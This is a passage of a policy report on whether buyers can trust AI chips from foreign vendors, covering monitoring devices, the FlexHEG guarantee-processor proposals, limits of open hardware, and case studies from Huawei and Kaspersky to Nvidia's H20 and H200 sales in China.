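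A flaw in the GPU's circuitry is also expensive to correct. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the flaw is in a separate monitoring device, the owner can replace that device and keep the GPU. Such a device can also be slow and simple, come from a supplier the checker trusts, and work with GPUs already in use.

But a monitoring device could be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one open design, scan the devices, take apart a random sample and physically limit how much data they can send. For the analysis, they propose a small "trusted cluster" of computers, with each side controlling what it most needs to protect. The inspecting side supplies and operates the machines. The inspected side controls the surrounding room, so it can block radio signals, search people as they leave and check how much information goes out.

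The engineering would be harder. Precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data centre, which means millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. A tap on a link that carries a terabyte per second would fill a one-terabyte drive every second, so it could keep only a sample of the data. Tapping the links between individual GPUs would reveal the most, but it would require redesigning some of Nvidia's technology. Encryption could also make the recordings useless unless the data centre shared its keys.

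Nobody has fully worked out how to prove, even from good recordings, that a cluster ran only the program its owner declared. The researchers therefore think external monitoring suits agreements that can still work despite some undeclared computing.

These proposals are meant to catch a dishonest chip user, while a foreign buyer worries about a dishonest vendor. A buyer could still use such taps to record its own network traffic. If American officials could get the information they wanted from a separate device, they would have less reason to ask for tracking functions in the GPU.

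The work on employees is also relevant to buyers. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told the RAND researchers that changing an existing chip's masks normally needs several layers of approval, which means many people in the company would know. This makes a late change to the silicon harder to keep secret, but a hidden function in firmware would probably need fewer accomplices.

### The FlexHEG proposals

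*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that would sit between an AI chip and the outside world. The device would let rival countries prove claims about their AI work, such as that they had not trained a model above a certain size, without revealing the model. The report is the first of three that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned on the idea, known as FlexHEG.

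The device has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor and the AI chip. If the enclosure detects an attempt to open it, it can erase both chips' secret keys and, in some versions, permanently disable the AI chip.

The guarantee processor's design, its software and the rules it checks would be public, while the AI chip could remain closed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours a design in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. This could expose or block many leaks, but it would not stop a timer built into the AI chip.

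Rivals would first have to trust the guarantee processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes several ways to build that trust. Experts from both sides could review an existing open design, such as the root of trust Caliptra, and ask its designers to justify every choice. They could also design a new processor together, which would make it harder for either side to hide a subtle weakness in it.

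The history of the DES encryption standard shows why reviewers need the reasons for a design as well as the design itself. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency influenced some of the standard's internal tables without explaining why, and many people suspected a backdoor. Around 1990, outside researchers discovered a method of attack that the tables resisted unusually well. The agency's influence had strengthened this part of the standard, but outsiders had been unable to tell that from the full design.

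If the two sides can't work together at all, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would accept a result only when both processors agreed. Neither side could secretly approve a forbidden action or send out data unless the other side's processor did the same. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude.

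This arrangement protects secrets better than it protects the buyer from a shutdown. If the AI chip works only while both processors agree, either side can stop it by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge the risk of sabotage and suggest using three processors and following the majority, so that one faulty or sabotaged processor could not stop the chip. But the third would have to come from a manufacturer independent of both rivals.

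### Who would inspect the devices

Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body oversee production, with a representative of each major bloc in the factory at all times. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would test about one finished device in a thousand much more thoroughly and photograph the circuits of at least some of these. Security researchers would also receive randomly chosen devices to attack.

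If the tests never missed an alteration, this sampling would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 1% chance if there were ten. The plan therefore also assigns finished devices to customers at random, so an attacker who got ten altered devices through the inspection could not choose which data centre received them.

### Objections to FlexHEG

The secure enclosure may be the weakest part. Petrie and Aarne concede that governments can probably break into the best existing enclosures, but don't know what this would cost per device. They argue that it would still be difficult to tamper with many devices in a data centre unnoticed, especially with cameras and inspections. An enclosure for a modern AI chip also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat without leaving openings for an attacker's tools.

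Time is another problem. The same report sets a target of large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimates that building the technology into new chips and waiting for them to replace older ones in leading AI development would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding a separate device to existing servers would be faster but easier to bypass. The report suggests that AI developers would normally accept an extra cost of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it.

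The most serious objection for a foreign buyer is that FlexHEG could become the kind of control the buyer fears. In one version, the guarantee processor would stop the AI chip unless it received a firmware update about every three months. A buyer who worried that the H20 contained an expiring licence would then have a chip deliberately designed with one.

Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system for controlling AI chips could be abused. They propose requiring several major countries to approve any new rule, so no single government could impose one. They would also separate the self-destruct mechanism from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger self-destruction remotely. The device could also be limited to verifying claims, which they say would give governments no new coercive power.

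That last reply is only partly convincing, because a later update could let the same hardware enforce rules. Buyers should accept the device only if they can veto updates and the chip keeps working when they do.

### Why publishing a design is not enough

FlexHEG depends on more than open designs because publishing a design does not prove that a delivered chip matches it. In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* (2019), the American hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang concluded that "open hardware is precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware". Even the complete set of masks for a modern processor would not help much, because the user has no practical way to compare them with the chip without destroying it.

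Reproducible builds largely solve this problem for software, but chips have no equivalent. The summary of Huang's talk *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware* therefore calls open source necessary but far from sufficient for trustable hardware.

Huang responded by building simpler devices. The Betrusted project aimed to build a small device for private communication from parts that its owner could inspect. It uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a regular grid of general-purpose circuits that the owner configures after buying it. The owner can load an open processor design onto the grid and change where each part goes, so someone who tampered with the FPGA at the factory would not know which circuits would later handle secrets.

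Petrie and Aarne suggest FPGAs for the guarantee processor for similar reasons. An FPGA is still a manufactured chip that could contain a trojan, and it is much slower than a chip made for one purpose. The lower speed is acceptable for checking messages or signatures, but it rules out FPGAs as a general replacement for leading GPUs.

In March 2023 bunnie Huang described a way to inspect chips already installed in finished products. The method, called IRIS, uses infrared light, which passes through silicon, to photograph the circuits from the back. It does not destroy the chip, so owners can examine the same chips they will use. But infrared waves are about a micrometre long, far too long to show individual transistors in a modern chip. The images can reveal the general layout and large changes, so the method is most useful for simple chips that their designers have made easy to inspect.

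### What a vendor could offer in an ordinary sale

Random selection would be the easiest of these ideas to use in a commercial sale. The vendor could let the buyer choose its chips from stock meant for many customers and replace any that the buyer destroyed during inspection. An attacker would then struggle to target that buyer. The sale is simpler than a warhead inspection in that the buyer keeps the chips and has the last chance to examine them. But random selection does not help against hidden functions in all of a vendor's chips, or with a model such as the H20 that the vendor made for a single country.

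If American law requires location checks but allows them outside the chip, as the March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act did, the vendor could put them in a small, separate module with a published design. The buyer could open a few modules at little cost and record everything the others sent. American officials would need evidence that the GPU had not been moved without its module, perhaps from a tamper-evident seal or occasional inspections. Both sides might accept this more readily than a signed firmware update that only Nvidia could read.

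A vendor could also let buyers choose the component that connects their GPUs to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne note that Amazon uses its own network cards in Nvidia's rack-sized NVL72 systems, so at least one large customer can already do this. A foreign buyer could block unexpected messages by using a card from a supplier it trusted. Like other network controls, the card would not stop a built-in timer.

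Jointly designed chips and paired processors are much less likely in an ordinary sale. Rival governments would have little time to agree on each design before the vendor replaced it. To sell to China, Nvidia might also have to let a Chinese-made processor handle all data entering and leaving its GPUs, and American export officials would have to approve the arrangement.

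## What happened when vendors offered evidence

No AI chip vendor appears to have let a foreign buyer pick chips at random or veto updates. But makers of phone networks, antivirus software and memory chips have faced similar suspicions, and some responded by offering source code, outside audits or new data centres. Their experience gives a rough idea of whether such evidence changes what buyers do.

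A buyer might reject a vendor that has offered evidence for at least three reasons, and each predicts different behaviour.

| Explanation | What the buyer should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| The evidence was inadequate | Say what is missing and relax the restrictions once the vendor supplies it |
| The buyer distrusts the vendor's government | Keep the restrictions however good the evidence is, and be strictest about sensitive uses |
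| The security claim serves trade or industrial policy | Tighten restrictions during trade disputes or when local products are available, and relax them when supplies run short |

These explanations can overlap. For example, a government that fears losing access to foreign chips has a security reason to support local chipmakers.

### Huawei's removal from British 5G networks

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive equipment in 5G networks, but none of the core that controls them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor, partly because of Chinese law, China's record of cyberattacks on Britain, and the poor engineering that reviewers in Banbury had found. The review therefore contributed to the limits on Huawei, but the NCSC also counted the Banbury centre among the measures that made the remaining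 risk manageable, which helped Huawei keep a role in the networks.

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department tightened its sanctions to stop factories abroad from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a licence. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be sure of managing the risks of future equipment. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, announced that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. He gave the American sanctions as the reason and cited no new discovery in Huawei's code.

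The sanctions only partly explain the decision. They affected future products, and the government accepted that there was no security case for removing Huawei's older 2G, 3G and 4G equipment. By the same logic, operators could have kept the 5G equipment they had already installed. Political pressure is probably part of the reason they had to remove it. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled to demand an end to Huawei's role, and President Trump claimed some of the credit on the day of the announcement.

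Inadequate evidence therefore explains the limits Britain placed on Huawei in January 2020 better than it explains the ban that followed. Britain had told Huawei for years what evidence was missing, but it imposed the ban when Huawei was finally making progress on binary equivalence.

Australia's decision more clearly reflected distrust of the vendor's government. Huawei proposed an evaluation centre there in 2012. In August 2018 the government effectively excluded the company from 5G because it judged that some vendors were likely to be subject to a foreign government's orders that conflicted with Australian law. It had found no combination of technical controls that would reduce the risk enough.

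### Kaspersky's transparency programme

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky probably did more than any other vendor to answer suspicions with evidence. In September 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove the company's software. A month later Kaspersky announced a transparency programme. It opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in November 2018 and later opened more than ten others around the world. Governments and business customers could read the source code of its main products and the rules it used to detect malicious software. They could also compile the code and compare the result with the version on sale.

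Kaspersky also moved data out of Russia. By late 2020 it was using data centres in Zurich to store and process suspicious files from customers in Europe, North America and several Asian countries. One of the four largest accounting firms audited how Kaspersky developed and released its detection rules. In Britain, Huawei never achieved this combination of code access, routine comparison of builds and relocated data.

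Kaspersky offered evidence, but on 20 June 2024 the Commerce Department still banned it from selling its software in the United States, and from updating existing copies after 29 September. The department acted under a 2019 executive order on technology from "foreign adversaries", which lets it prohibit transactions that pose an unacceptable risk without having to prove that the company has harmed anyone.

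The department said it imposed the ban because Kaspersky was subject to Russian law, its software had deep access to customers' computers, and the company could install malicious code or withhold important updates. Kaspersky had proposed further safeguards, including checks by an independent third party, but the department concluded that they would not remove the risk. Kaspersky replied that the decision was based on the political climate and theoretical concerns rather than an evaluation of its products.

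Both descriptions are largely accurate. The department was worried about what Russia could make Kaspersky do in future, which a review of today's code cannot show. This problem is unusually severe for antivirus software because its detection rules change several times a day. Germany's cybersecurity agency had used similar reasoning in March 2022, when it warned against Kaspersky's software three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The agency did not claim to have found a backdoor.

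Kaspersky's departure from the US market showed that a vendor can use its update channel to replace a program entirely. In September 2024, many American customers found that Kaspersky's program had removed itself and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus software. Kaspersky had arranged the transfer to keep customers protected, but some said they had received no warning. A buyer that had reviewed the old program's source code would have learned nothing about its replacement.

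### China's review of Micron

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened its review of the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023. It announced 51 days later that Micron had failed, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying the company's products. The CAC said the products had relatively serious security problems but did not name a product, a vulnerability or a test. The day after the announcement, Micron's chief financial officer said the company still did not know what the concerns were.

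The ruling also affected buyers it did not formally cover. According to Geopolitechs, some infrastructure operators removed Micron's chips from their supply chains, and other Chinese companies became very cautious about dealing with Micron. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had not recovered.

A trade-policy motive fits this case well. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and blacklisted China's leading maker of flash memory two months later. Chinese buyers could replace Micron's products fairly easily with memory from South Korean or domestic suppliers. The CAC may have found a real flaw and kept it secret, but that secrecy would have given Micron no public way to correct the flaw and left other buyers unable to protect themselves.

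### Nvidia's unpublished reply

The CAC has treated Nvidia more ambiguously. In August 2025, Jensen Huang said the company had "put to rest" the idea that the H20 had a backdoor (Kurtenbach, 2025, *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*). Neither Nvidia nor the CAC appears to have published the company's reply, so outsiders do not know whether it contained design documents, test results or only a denial. By early December 2026, the CAC had announced no verdict on the H20, and there was no sign of a formal cybersecurity review like the one Micron faced.

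Without waiting for a verdict, the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from using the H20. On 21 July 2025, ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors. Geopolitechs reports that the ministry suggested people in sensitive posts could use domestic chips.

Over the following weeks, companies received similar notices about the H20. The notices discouraged its use most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government, but did not ban it outright, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Nvidia responded that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure", as Capital Brief's *China tells companies not to use Nvidia H20 chips in fresh guidance* reports. That response described the chip's intended use and offered no new evidence about what was inside it.

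Global Trade Alert (2025), a project that tracks trade restrictions, lists these reported Chinese measures:

| Date | Reported measure |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | Discouraged the use of certain foreign AI chips |
| 17 September 2025 | Banned technology companies from buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D |
| 5 November 2025 | Banned foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres |
| 14 January 2026 | Restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 |
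| 20 May 2026 | Restricted imports of the RTX 5090D V2, an Nvidia gaming chip |

The September order concerned a workstation chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits. The CAC told companies to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. Buyers were probably testing mostly for performance, but a regulator that wanted better security evidence would have had little reason to stop them from examining the chip. The order came days after China found that Nvidia had broken its antitrust law, according to Gordon's *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (2025).

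The November measure covered every foreign AI chip in state-funded data centres, so no evidence about an individual product could satisfy it. Distrust of foreign governments and support for local industry could explain the measure equally well.

### The H200 approvals

In January 2026 the United States began to consider H200 exports to China case by case. This time the Chinese government held up the sales. In May Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from the chip in China and was unsure whether China would allow any imports.

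In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The article says officials had hesitated partly to protect Chinese chipmakers, and had also cited cybersecurity. High demand for AI processors helped change their minds.

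*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that applicants had to explain why they needed an Nvidia chip instead of a local one. Neither article mentions new security evidence from Nvidia or a security test that the H200 had to pass. A test could have happened privately, but the reported conditions are what we would expect from industrial policy.

Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but the Chinese government wanted them to keep the hardware outside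 the mainland to support domestic chipmakers.

Fear of a backdoor doesn't easily explain that preference. If the H200 could leak data or shut down on command, it could also do so in an overseas data centre, where the Chinese company would probably have less control over the building and network. But keeping the chips abroad prevents Chinese infrastructure from depending on them, so security may still have been part of the reason. In November the United States announced tighter controls aimed at overseas data centres, which made this arrangement less attractive, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

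### Chinese buyers' continuing demand

Many Chinese buyers kept looking for Nvidia chips throughout this period. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, worth over $35 billion. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5–10% of what they had requested.

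Kwon (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that the new card performs about as well as the workstation chip that the CAC had told companies to drop a year earlier. Chinese companies had been reluctant to buy the older chip because it was expensive for its performance, but the older chip's price in China doubled as computing power became scarcer. Nothing public suggests that Nvidia offered better security evidence in the meantime. Orders for the new card do not prove that China will let it in, though, since Nvidia did not plan commercial deliveries until early 2027.

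Some buyers with military links also obtained the chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an researches military aircraft and missiles. Despite being on the US trade blacklist, it bought two H200s for its management school from a Chinese supplier in October 2026, for 874,700 yuan (about $130,000). In January its cybersecurity school had awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, to train AI models. Reuters found the purchase and the contracts in procurement records, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

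A cybersecurity school should understand the risk of a backdoor better than most customers. It may have decided that the risk was small, or accepted it for work that was not secret. The records do not show whether the university tested the chips or isolated them from outside networks. Its choice is also weak evidence of the central government's views, since the government may not have known about the two small contracts.

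The demand extends well beyond one university. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese documents and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia chips. That total includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never go ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), which carried the findings. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that a blacklisted national computing centre continued to obtain Nvidia products.

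Estimates of Nvidia's sales in China differ widely. Huang said the company's market share had fallen from 95% to zero, while the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still supplied 34% of AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how restricted chips reached their users. It is therefore unclear how many buyers the security warnings deterred.

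Industrial policy explains the Chinese government's decisions after August 2025 better than any gaps in Nvidia's evidence do. The government never said publicly what Nvidia's reply lacked, and it relaxed its H200 restrictions when computing power was short. Distrust of the American government explains why the warnings were strongest for sensitive work. It may also explain the timing of the H20 summons, which came while Congress was considering location checks. It is still unknown whether the CAC found anything in the H20, or whether any evidence from Nvidia could have persuaded it.

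### Cases where evidence helped

An American vendor can sometimes satisfy Chinese security officials. From 2021, Chinese authorities kept Teslas out of military sites and some government compounds because the cars' cameras might collect sensitive data. In April 2024, China's car industry association and a national cybersecurity body announced that 76 models from six companies, including Tesla's Shanghai-built cars, met data rules. Among other things, the rules required cars to obscure the faces of people outside and to process cabin data inside the vehicle by default. Tesla said local authorities then lifted restrictions on its cars.

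Tesla had advantages over Nvidia. The rules it had to meet were specific enough to test, and it already stored its Chinese customers' data in China. It also employed thousands of people at its Shanghai factory, so industrial policy favoured letting it in. The announcement came the day Elon Musk, its chief executive, met China's premier in Beijing, which suggests that politics also helped. The case still weakens the idea that China rejects all evidence from American companies.

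Microsoft had earlier regained some access to the Chinese government market by giving customers more control. China barred Windows 8 from central government purchases in 2014. Three years later, Microsoft and a state-owned Chinese company introduced a special edition of Windows 10 that let agencies manage updates and use their own encryption. But by the end of 2019, Chinese authorities had reportedly told government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years.

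Evidence also helped the Norwegian transport organiser Ruter. By testing buses, it found which connection to the manufacturer it needed to control. Like the Chinese authorities in the Tesla case, Ruter had a specific concern it could test. In each of these cases the buyer also had or gained some control over data, updates or connections, so it did not have to rely entirely on the vendor's honesty.

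There is little sign that foreign buyers outside China require security evidence before they buy AI chips. In November 2025 the United States approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions, so in this case the buyers had to provide the assurance. Nvidia's lead in performance gives customers a strong reason to buy its chips even if they have doubts about security.

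Huawei has had more trouble selling its Ascend AI chips abroad, but it isn't clear that a lack of security evidence is the reason. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to deploy 3,000 of them, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. The US Commerce Department had warned the previous week that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate American export rules. Bloomberg reported that July that Huawei was also offering small quantities to customers in the Gulf and Thailand, but no deal had been confirmed. Even with perfect proof that an Ascend chip had no hidden functions, a foreign buyer could still have worried about American penalties or whether Huawei could make enough chips to fill the order.
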